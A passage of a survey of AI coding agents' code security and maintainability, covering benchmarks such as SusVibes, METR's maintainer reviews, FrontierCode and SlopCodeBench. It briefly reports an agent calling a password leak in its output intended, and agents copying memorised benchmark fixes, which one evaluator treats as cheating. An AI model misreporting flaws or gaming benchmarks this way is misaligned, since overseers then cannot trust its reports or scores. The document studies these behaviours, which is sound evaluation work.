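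In a task from syft, a tool that lists the software components in a product, the agents had to restore a nine-line block of settings that includes a password. Syft prints the neighbouring settings in its reports. All six agents followed the existing pattern and copied the labels from those settings, so their versions printed the password too. This was a security flaw because people often publish the reports. Fable 5 ran the tool, saw the whole block in the report and described this as intended. Two different labels would have kept the password out of the report.

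The syft specification may have contributed to this result. It stated that this block of settings appears in the report but did not specify the labels, and a human developer could easily have read that as a reason to print everything in the block.

The distinction between local checks and policies fits the two ends of the table better than the middle. Code injection, where the program runs a user's text as its own code, has a joint rate of only 4.9%, although its family averages 23.9%. Missing authentication, which seems to be a matter of policy, has a rate of 33.3%, while one type of memory error has a rate of only 13.9%, but each figure comes from just two vulnerabilities. The result in the bottom row is more reliable than its eight vulnerabilities suggest, because only one of the six agents' 144 attempts on them was both functional and secure.

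Newer agents may be getting better at policies. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a SusVibes task from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original code let anyone on the network read the error log, which could contain sensitive data. Fable 5.1 identified that the route to the log bypassed the login check and wrote a route that required login. It had instructions to follow security best practices, and the project's other code showed where login was necessary. In syft, by contrast, nothing marks the password as different from the settings around it.

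The hostile customer name in the invoice exporter is more like the syft case. Nothing in the export code shows that a spreadsheet program will later treat the name as a formula, so an agent has to know this already or infer it from how accountants use CSV files.

### Longer work and security

In these tests, agents that worked longer did not do better, which suggests that they did not neglect security because they ran out of time. Fable 5 took the fewest turns per task and had the highest joint rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns and had lower rates. The models also differ in skill, so comparing solutions from the same model is more informative. An agent's secure solutions generally took about as many turns as those that worked but were vulnerable. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, which spent noticeably more turns on their secure solutions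 to the largest tasks. On SusVibes, Compagna reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 75 tool calls per task, compared with 42 for Fable 5.1, but had the lower joint rate.

The agents in these examples also stopped long before they had to. Kimi-K3 used 27 of its 500 turns on the importer, and GLM-5.3 used nine on syft. This is evidence against competition for effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, at least within a single task. It is more likely that the agents never considered the attack. But nobody varied the turn limit, so this isn't a direct test.

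Wu and colleagues suspect that training agents to pass tests is part of the reason, but they can't confirm this with their benchmark, which measures agents only after training.

### One added sentence

Wu and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from tasks not mentioning security. They reran four of the agents on all 450 tasks and added a sentence to each task, asking for an implementation that meets the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

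| Model | Functional pass rate with reminder (change in points) | Joint rate without reminder | Joint rate with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.6% (−1.5) | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.6% (+0.5) | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.8% (+2.5) | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.4% (−3.2) | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four agents, the sentence raised the joint rate by 15.6 to 21.5 points, with almost no loss of functionality. These agents could evidently write more secure code than they had without the sentence, like the students who would have protected the passwords for a real employer. But most solutions remained insecure even when security was requested.

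The reminder helped most with weaknesses that have a standard fix. The three agents reached joint rates of about 50% for deserialisation, path handling and memory safety. The rates for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest. An agent can't learn from a general request for security that a particular setting is a password or that a particular folder is private.

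Results on SusVibes were less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of hint on Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. In the first, the agent chose the likely weaknesses from a list, then wrote the code with them in mind. Its joint rate rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its functional pass rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. In the second, the researchers named the type of weakness the task involved. The joint rate rose to 15.1% and the functional pass rate fell to 55.4%. The hints made some insecure solutions secure, but they also led the agent to break code that had been both working and secure.

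The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The 11.8% on SusVibes already included a general reminder about security, so Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of adding a more specific hint, whereas Wu and colleagues compared a reminder with no reminder. Claude 4 Sonnet is also a much older model than the four that Wu and colleagues reminded. Perhaps newer agents can handle security without neglecting functions, but nobody has run both experiments on the same agent. Vero and colleagues also reported that functions suffered when prompts mentioned security, and *SecureVibe* (2026), a paper on training agents to write secure code, found the same when the model received security hints.

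Choosing the weaknesses in advance was itself difficult. Claude picked about seven types per task, although the average task involved only one, and still often missed the right one. Even among the solutions that worked and were secure, its picks covered only two-thirds of the relevant types.

A reminder that mentions several qualities may not work as well. In Kadam's tests on CWEval, a benchmark of short programs, a general instruction to write high-quality code lowered the joint rate for three of four models and raised it for the fourth.

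### Selected tasks and remembered code

The joint rates do not estimate how much of all AI-written code is secure, because every task in SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark is based on code that a person once wrote insecurely. Wu and colleagues also favoured the harder cases among the published flaws, with long fixes in large projects. Agents would presumably do better on ordinary code, where there may be no similar mistake to make.

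The selection of tasks also prevents a comparison with people. A task is in the benchmark only if the original developers failed it, so a joint rate of 25% doesn't show that an agent does better than programmers in general. Other programmers might have avoided most of these flaws, and neither research team gave the tasks to a control group of people. The password experiments suggest that people who are told nothing about security would also leave many flaws, but those experiments cover only one well-known problem.

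Results are still poor in studies that don't depend on past mistakes. The *BaxBench* tasks came from the researchers' own specifications, and even the best current models fail four in ten of them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications built with AI agents and put online, and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. That figure looks worse than the benchmark results partly because a whole application has room for many more mistakes than a single task.

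The tests can also be wrong about individual solutions. A solution that passes has withstood only the known attack, and a test written for one particular fix may reject a different fix that is just as safe. Zhao and colleagues had people check every SusVibes security test for this and removed 14 of 200 tasks. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the early scoring of SusVibes wrongly passed some solutions and wrongly failed others. A solution for the image library Pillow got credit even though it failed the only security test, because the scoring program counted failures without checking which tests had failed.

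Memorization can raise or lower the scores, because most of these projects are public and a model may have seen both the vulnerable code and the fix in training. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the experts found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original code with its vulnerability. On SusVibes, agents more often benefited from remembering the fix, and some copied long comments from it word for word. Endor Labs treats this as cheating and removes such solutions from its scores, which lowered Opus 5's joint rate from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%.

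The 35 Java applications are a partial check on whether agents score low because the models remember the vulnerable originals. These applications are based on flaws inside companies, so the models are less likely to have seen the code. The pooled joint rate on them is 17.8%, somewhat below the average for the whole benchmark, so remembering can't be the main reason for the low scores. However, the Java tasks also include more of the weaknesses that agents handle badly.

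The agents that Wu and colleagues tested already have successors. On SusVibes, replacing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in Claude Code raised the joint rate from 19.6% to 37.4%, so the best agents now would probably score above 25.1% on the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

Even at the newer rate, a team can't tell from the functional tests which solutions are safe to use. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions on SusVibes, of which 67 were secure. Haynes assumes that an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to review each one. Checking all 156 would then cost about $7,800, more than ten times the $672 it cost to run the agent.

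## Maintainers' reviews of AI code that passed its tests

Hidden tests can't distinguish the invoice exporter with the euro sign typed in eleven places from the one that stores currencies, but a person who knows the code can by reading it. In open-source projects, maintainers review each proposed set of changes, called a patch, and decide whether to merge it into the main version of the program. A merge is a completion point in the sense that someone with authority has accepted the work.

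A March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that maintainers would merge about half of the AI-written patches that had passed their tests. This figure is adjusted for strict reviewing.

### METR's review of 296 patches

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which the leading system has since reached 97%. In each of its 500 tasks, an agent receives a reported issue from an open-source project and the code from before the fix. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the automated grader then runs tests that failed on the old code and must now pass, along with tests that passed before and must still pass.

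METR recruited four active maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same issues, which the projects had already merged.

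METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, although they may have recognised some of the human ones or guessed from an AI system's style. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how far the patch had come towards being mergeable. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, but without the project's automated checks. Because the agents weren't instructed to write tests, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review more lenient towards AI than a real one.

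In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed a small number of patches by one model on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, against about 17 in the newer sample, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The changes in the newer study were also so small that an agent had little room to design anything badly.

### The adjustment and the gap

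The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest rate any author could expect and divided every acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

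After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score. Before it, the gap was 35 points, and acceptance rates were only a third to a half of the test scores. The "about half" figure is adjusted, and the maintainers actually rejected a larger share of the passing patches.

Dividing by 68% corrects for reviewers who refuse good patches but not for reviewers who accept bad ones. The 68% is also rough because it comes from 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. At 54% the gap would shrink, but only to about 17 points, and at 80% it would grow to about 30.

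METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. If the tests were too strict, some of those patches would have been mergeable and the real gap would be smaller. OpenAI has warned that tests from open-source projects can be overly strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. METR checked the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. METR hadn't chosen the 31 at random, but correcting for the error rate in this sample left the results much the same.

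The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's own.

METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. These figures are less stable than the percentages because the benchmark has few long tasks.

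### Reasons for refusal

It would be easy to read the whole gap as neglected quality, but the maintainers' reasons don't support that. They chose among three:

- The patch has a failure of core functionality, meaning that it doesn't resolve the issue or contains bugs.
- It breaks other code in the project.
- Its code quality is poor, for example because it is verbose or ignores the project's standards.

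The first two reasons are functional failures that the tests missed, so better tests would have closed part of the gap without anyone considering code quality. But the counts may understate code-quality problems, because each refused patch is counted under only one main reason. A patch with a bug and a confusing structure might appear only as a functional failure.

The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

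METR's "code quality" category roughly corresponds to maintainability, as judged by someone who expects to maintain the code. METR had no separate categories for security, performance or usability. A maintainer's acceptance is also weak evidence that code is secure, since developers had once accepted the vulnerable code on which the SusVibes tasks are based.

### Merged code that maintainers would refuse

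The 68% acceptance rate for human patches may be more interesting than the AI scores. The projects' own reviewers had accepted all 47 patches, but current maintainers of the same projects requested changes to about 15 of them. This disagreement is unsurprising for a quality with no precise criterion, since two people may disagree about whether code is clean enough even when they get the same result from running the same test.

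The maintainers' progress estimates support this reading. On average, they put the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of the patches at least 80% of the way there. They mostly agreed that the work was nearly done but disagreed about what remained to be done before a merge, and METR attributes this disagreement partly to subjectivity.

Other explanations are possible. The issues were old, and a project's standards may have risen since. The reviewers lacked the automated checks, and perhaps the discussion, that had reassured the original reviewers. Some of the patches may have been faulty all along. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found many such faults when it built *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark based on merged open-source work. In 80% of tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often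 because an audit found subtle errors. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code.

METR's design can't separate these explanations, because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. It compares a review done today with a decision made years ago. A cleaner test would give the same patch to two maintainers of one project in the same week.

The meaning of the adjusted scores depends on why maintainers refused the human patches. If the refusals were mostly a matter of taste, 68% measures noise, and dividing by it is reasonable. If the patches had real defects, 68% is closer to a measure of the quality of human work, and an adjusted score of 50% means that a model did half as well as people whose code was imperfect. Either way, a merge doesn't establish that a second qualified person would have accepted the code.

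### The disputed trend

METR also compared how fast the two scores rose from one model to the next. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it depends on which models are included. Without GPT-5, which wasn't the leading model on this benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automated ones. METR describes the evidence for a slower rise in acceptance as weak.

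One commentator went much further, arguing online that acceptance hadn't risen since early 2025 and that language models had therefore not become better at programming for over a year. The commentator predicted each model's acceptance rate from those of the other four and found that a flat line gave smaller errors than a rising one. Others replied that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and ends just before a jump in ability that many programmers noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

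The critics seem to have the better case. Five models are too few to distinguish a flat trend from a gentle slope, and a flat acceptance rate doesn't imply that nothing improved. For example, Claude 4 Opus turned failed attempts into working patches with poor style, but the acceptance rate hardly changed. The claim is also out of date, since later models have made clear gains on tests of mergeability.

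METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. Another limitation of the result is that Claude 4.5 Sonnet is more than a year old.

### Turning a maintainer's judgment into criteria

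METR's method is hard to repeat for every new model because maintainers have to read every patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, instead had maintainers write down their requirements in advance. More than twenty developers of well-known open-source projects built 150 tasks from their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task. An agent gets a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing and style, and has to infer the other requirements from the code.

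A program then grades the solution by several methods:

| What the criteria cover | How the program checks it |
|---|---|
| Requested behaviour | It runs hidden tests. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the agent's function names. |
| Existing features, build and style rules | It runs the project's own commands, which must finish without errors. |
| The agent's own tests | It runs them on the original code, where they must fail. |
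| Scope | It checks which files the agent changed and by how much. |
| Code quality | A language model reads the changes and scores them against a written question. |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a criterion that a solution must meet to be merged, such as giving correct results, running fast enough or leaving unrelated files unchanged. Non-blockers typically concern style or readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

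If the invoice exporter were such a task, its maintainer could require, as a blocker, that the currency appear in only one place. A solution with eleven euro signs would then score zero even if its files were perfect. A solution that met every blocker but had confusing variable names might score 90%.

A real task of this kind comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to create a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings, and use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to standard error, where the function also currently sends its text. The user sees the same warning as with the maintainer's version. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so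 the solution failed.

No test of the program's current output could have caught that. But the criterion is a prediction that someone will want to change the function, and a maintainer who thought this unlikely might have merged the patch. Benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench, where agents have to extend their own earlier code, test more directly whether poor structure causes problems later.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such criteria is inherently subjective, and they check them extensively. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The author must also write four solutions of different quality to confirm that the scores distinguish between them. Other developers and a Cognition researcher then review the task.

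These checks make the grading consistent by applying a standard set in advance by the maintainer who wrote the task. They don't remove the disagreement that METR found. Another maintainer of jsonschema could have chosen different blockers, and an agent that failed one set might have passed the other.

### FrontierCode 2.0 and its scores

Cognition released the second version in October 2026. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more repositories, its tasks have 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code. It also includes security patches and performance improvements.

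Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correctness that an agent can infer from the request and the code without being told. For example, if a request mentions only that the CSV export mishandles hostile customer names, an agent that fixes it but leaves the same bug in the PDF export would fail. Such omissions are functional faults, so a low score on FrontierCode, like a refusal in METR's study, is only partly evidence about non-functional qualities.

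The newer version is harder for every model that Cognition compared:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
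| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The 49.1% figure is the model's average score, not the share of its solutions that a maintainer would merge. Solutions that fail a blocker score zero and the others rarely earn full marks, so at least 49.1% of solutions must have cleared every blocker. If the passing solutions averaged 85%, for instance, about 58% of all solutions would have passed. At most 51% failed a blocker, and some of those failures were functional.

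Cognition also has a stake in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents the company's own coding model and leads with the model's score on version 1.1. SWE-2 ranked third on that version and sixth on the next. The harder tasks are probably enough to explain the drop, even if Cognition's model was not fitted too closely to the older ones, because Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built SWE-2, lost an even larger share of its score. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning the answers, which also prevents outsiders from judging whether the blockers are reasonable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the earlier version, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

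### Merges in daily work

Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, covers developers' everyday work with these models, which neither METR nor Cognition measured. It reports that when a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, most of its users in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8 and their merge rates barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 didn't reliably increase merged work either, although starting to use a coding agent raised it considerably.

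This doesn't show that the newer models write code of the same quality as the older ones. Developers can correct a patch before they submit it, and a team can merge only as much as its reviewers have time to read. A better model might therefore mean that developers make fewer corrections, or that fewer problems remain in the code, without changing the number of merges.

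## Studies of AI-written code as it is changed later

A maintainer who merges a patch is predicting, among other things, that the next person can change it without much trouble. Maintainability in this sense is the effort that later changes are expected to take, so the most direct way to check the prediction is to observe a later change. Several groups of researchers have done this for AI-written code, and their results range from a steady decline in maintainability to no detectable difference.

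### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that grow in stages called checkpoints, 196 in total. At a problem's first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, the agent starts a new session with an extended specification and the code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation. The agent cannot see the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure and then has to work with that choice at later checkpoints.

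In one of the problems, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version looks for text in Python files, and the second also covers JavaScript and C++. The third finds code with a particular structure, the fourth can rewrite what it finds, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties the first version closely to Python will have to undo that work at the second checkpoint and perhaps again at the fifth. This is similar to the invoice exporter's currency problem, except that the new requirements are certain to arrive.

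None of the 15 models tested completed any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 29 of 196. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from all earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% when the earlier tests were excluded, and 66.8% when only the tests of core behaviour were counted.

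These solve rates are weak evidence about maintainability. Agents failed many tests of unusual cases that they had to infer from the specification, which is a functional failure. The average cost of a checkpoint also rose 2.2-fold from the start of a problem to the end, but the later requests may have been harder. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also measured the code itself.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

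Their first measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in it. Each function f gets a mass that also depends on its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

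Suppose the invoice exporter consists of three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dates | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Fetch the invoices | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Write the file | 8 | 25 | 8 × 5 = 40 |

No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. The developer then adds Swiss francs and a tax column by adding branches to the function that writes the file. That function now has a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, which gives it a mass of 72. The total mass is 94, so erosion rises to 72/94, or 0.77. If the developer had put the new decisions into a fourth function with a complexity of 5, erosion would have stayed at 0. The increase is so large because the program is tiny. In a program with hundreds of functions, one such function would make little difference.

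The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines) / (all lines)

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated, and a line that is both counts once. If a 200-line program has 40 wasteful lines and 30 duplicated ones, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 60/200, or 0.3. The researchers wrote 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once after creating it.

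Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. One example is Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. At the first checkpoint, the main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, and the function had grown to 240 lines and a complexity of 92. If the line counts include only source lines, the function's mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425.

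Human-written programs also deteriorate, so Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements on up to 30 past versions of each of 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose in | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
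| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The agents' code was worse on both measures and deteriorated faster, although verbosity also rose in most of the human projects. The speeds are hard to compare because each step for an agent is a whole new specification, while each step for a human project is the gap between two sampled versions. Most of the human projects were also established, while the agents' programs were new and growing quickly. A fairer test would have people build the same 36 programs. The verbosity scores may also be biased against agents because the researchers based some of the patterns on waste they had seen in agents' code, a problem the erosion scores don't have.

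### Quality instructions and newer models

In the main experiment, the researchers told each agent to write a program that fully solves the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." They did not ask for good structure, and their wording gave the agents some reason to think that nobody wanted it.

The researchers then tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The first listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The second told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it up. The first prompt lowered average erosion over whole runs by 34% to 58% and average verbosity by 28% to 36%, depending on the model.

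The paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction in erosion and verbosity at the start of a run. Its abstract gives up to a third for both, while a later summary gives up to 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. The whole-run averages, which agree with the paper's results table, fit the later figures better. A third is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion.

The better start mostly didn't slow the decline, which continued at about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 with the list of habits was the one exception, and its code was cleaner at the end than at the beginning. The two prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and the share of checkpoints solved fell by 2.4 points with the list and 3.6 points with the planning prompt.

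The list did much better than the general requests for high-quality code that Kadam tested, probably because it named specific faults. But the two measures count some of those same faults, so an agent that avoids oversized functions will score well on erosion whether or not its program has become easier to change.

Newer models have made little progress on the strict score. The benchmark's leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes these runs, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

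| Model | Reasoning effort | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
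| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The top score has risen only from 29 checkpoints to 32. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at extra-high effort is below the human average of 0.19, but every model's erosion is still well above the human average of 0.34. The leaderboard doesn't label which prompt each run used, and it includes some older runs that used the quality prompts, so the newer figures may not all come from the minimal prompt.

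The two Opus 5.5 runs are consistent with the theory that qualities such as good structure are neglected when effort is scarce. At extra-high effort, a checkpoint cost about four times as much and erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, although the model solved 25 checkpoints instead of 28. However, GPT-6 Sol's code hardly changed with more effort, and each figure comes from a single run.

### When other developers make the next change

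Erosion is only a proxy for the time that a later change takes. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured that time directly in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each solution to new developers, who had to extend it without AI. If AI had made the code harder to understand or modify, the new developers should have taken longer to extend the AI-assisted solutions.

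The first group of developers had a median completion time 30.7% shorter with AI assistants than without. When a second group extended the resulting code, neither their completion time nor the quality of the extended code differed significantly between code originally written with AI and code written without it. A further statistical analysis suggested that any advantage to the second group from AI use in the original work was small at most and very uncertain.

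The researchers measured code quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls as a file accumulates known structural problems. CodeScene sells this metric and employs the lead author, Markus Borg (not the Borg of the 2003 interview study). This is a reason for caution about the CodeHealth results, including a possible small improvement when habitual AI users wrote the original code. It matters less for the main finding, which is about completion time and doesn't rely on CodeHealth.

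Finding "no significant difference" also doesn't prove that the two kinds of code were equally maintainable, and the experiment covered one application and one round of changes. The more serious limit is that it took place in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines or answered questions in a chat. A developer still put the solution together and could notice a badly placed currency sign, whereas a coding agent may write the whole feature before anyone looks at it.

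### When an agent makes the next change

Two studies from 2026 use a similar design to test code written by coding agents, but in these an agent also makes the later changes. In both, an agent attempts the same task twice, building once on developers' code and once on agents' code.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started with 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewritten version only if it passed every test that the original passed and did not already solve the task. An agent then attempted the task on both the original and the rewritten code.

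The study tested four models on four benchmarks, giving 16 comparisons. In 12 of them, agents solved fewer tasks on agent-written code than on developer-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of large changes to professional code. Agents did better on agent-written code in three comparisons, one of which included only 16 tasks, and equally well on both in the remaining one. Across all models and benchmarks, there were 454 cases in which an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions of the code. In 64.3% of these, it succeeded on the developers' version, a share too large to be due to chance.

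In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects and gave them to five coding systems, each with two models. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. The agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work. The gap widened to 14.0 points when the program also had to pass the tests for the earlier changes.

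To find out whether the agents' code was harder to work with or just already broken, Pan and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the agent's earlier code had passed the earlier tests. The last two columns show the share of cases in which the finished program passed both the new and the earlier tests.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Cases | Starting from developers' code | Starting from agent's own code |
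|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The disadvantage comes entirely from the first row. When the inherited code worked, agents did at least as well on their own code as on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt left by agents consists mainly of failing tests rather than code that is hard to maintain.

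The 1.9% is less surprising given that nobody asked the second agent to repair the earlier work and the tests that would have revealed the faults were hidden. In an ordinary project, the tests for one change usually stay in the repository, where the next author can run them. The old faults also hindered new work. When the starting code already failed earlier tests, the agents' success rate on the new task alone was 7.6 percentage points lower.

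One of the paper's examples does look like a problem of structure. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developer had defined the accepted number types once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised, much like the euro sign typed in eleven places. On a later task, the same agent succeeded with the developer's version and failed with its own. Overall, though, the agents' code wasn't at a disadvantage. Among 619 cases with working code whose next task wasn't already solved, agents succeeded only with the developers' version 36 times and only with their own version 53 times.

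The two studies seem to disagree, because Patel and colleagues also used only agent code that passed the existing tests, yet still found a gap. Part of the explanation may be that two functions can pass the same tests but behave differently. Patel and colleagues found that agents had often changed how a function checks its input or reports errors. For example, an agent's version might return an empty value where the developer's raised an error. No existing test covered the difference, but the next task might depend on it. Among the 405 analysable cases in which only one version succeeded, such a change multiplied the odds that it was the developers' version by 1.83.

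A language model that examined the failed attempts on agent-written code could trace the failing test to such a difference in only about a fifth of them. In those cases, the difference is arguably a functional fault that earlier tests missed and that came to light only when someone built on the code.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of 806 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and followed both groups until August 2025.

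The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If warnings from a static analyser rose from 100 to 156 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 120 in the matched ones, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 156/120, an increase of 30%. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed alike without Cursor. They followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

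| Measure | Estimated effect of Cursor |
|---|---|
| Number of commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6%, not significant |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
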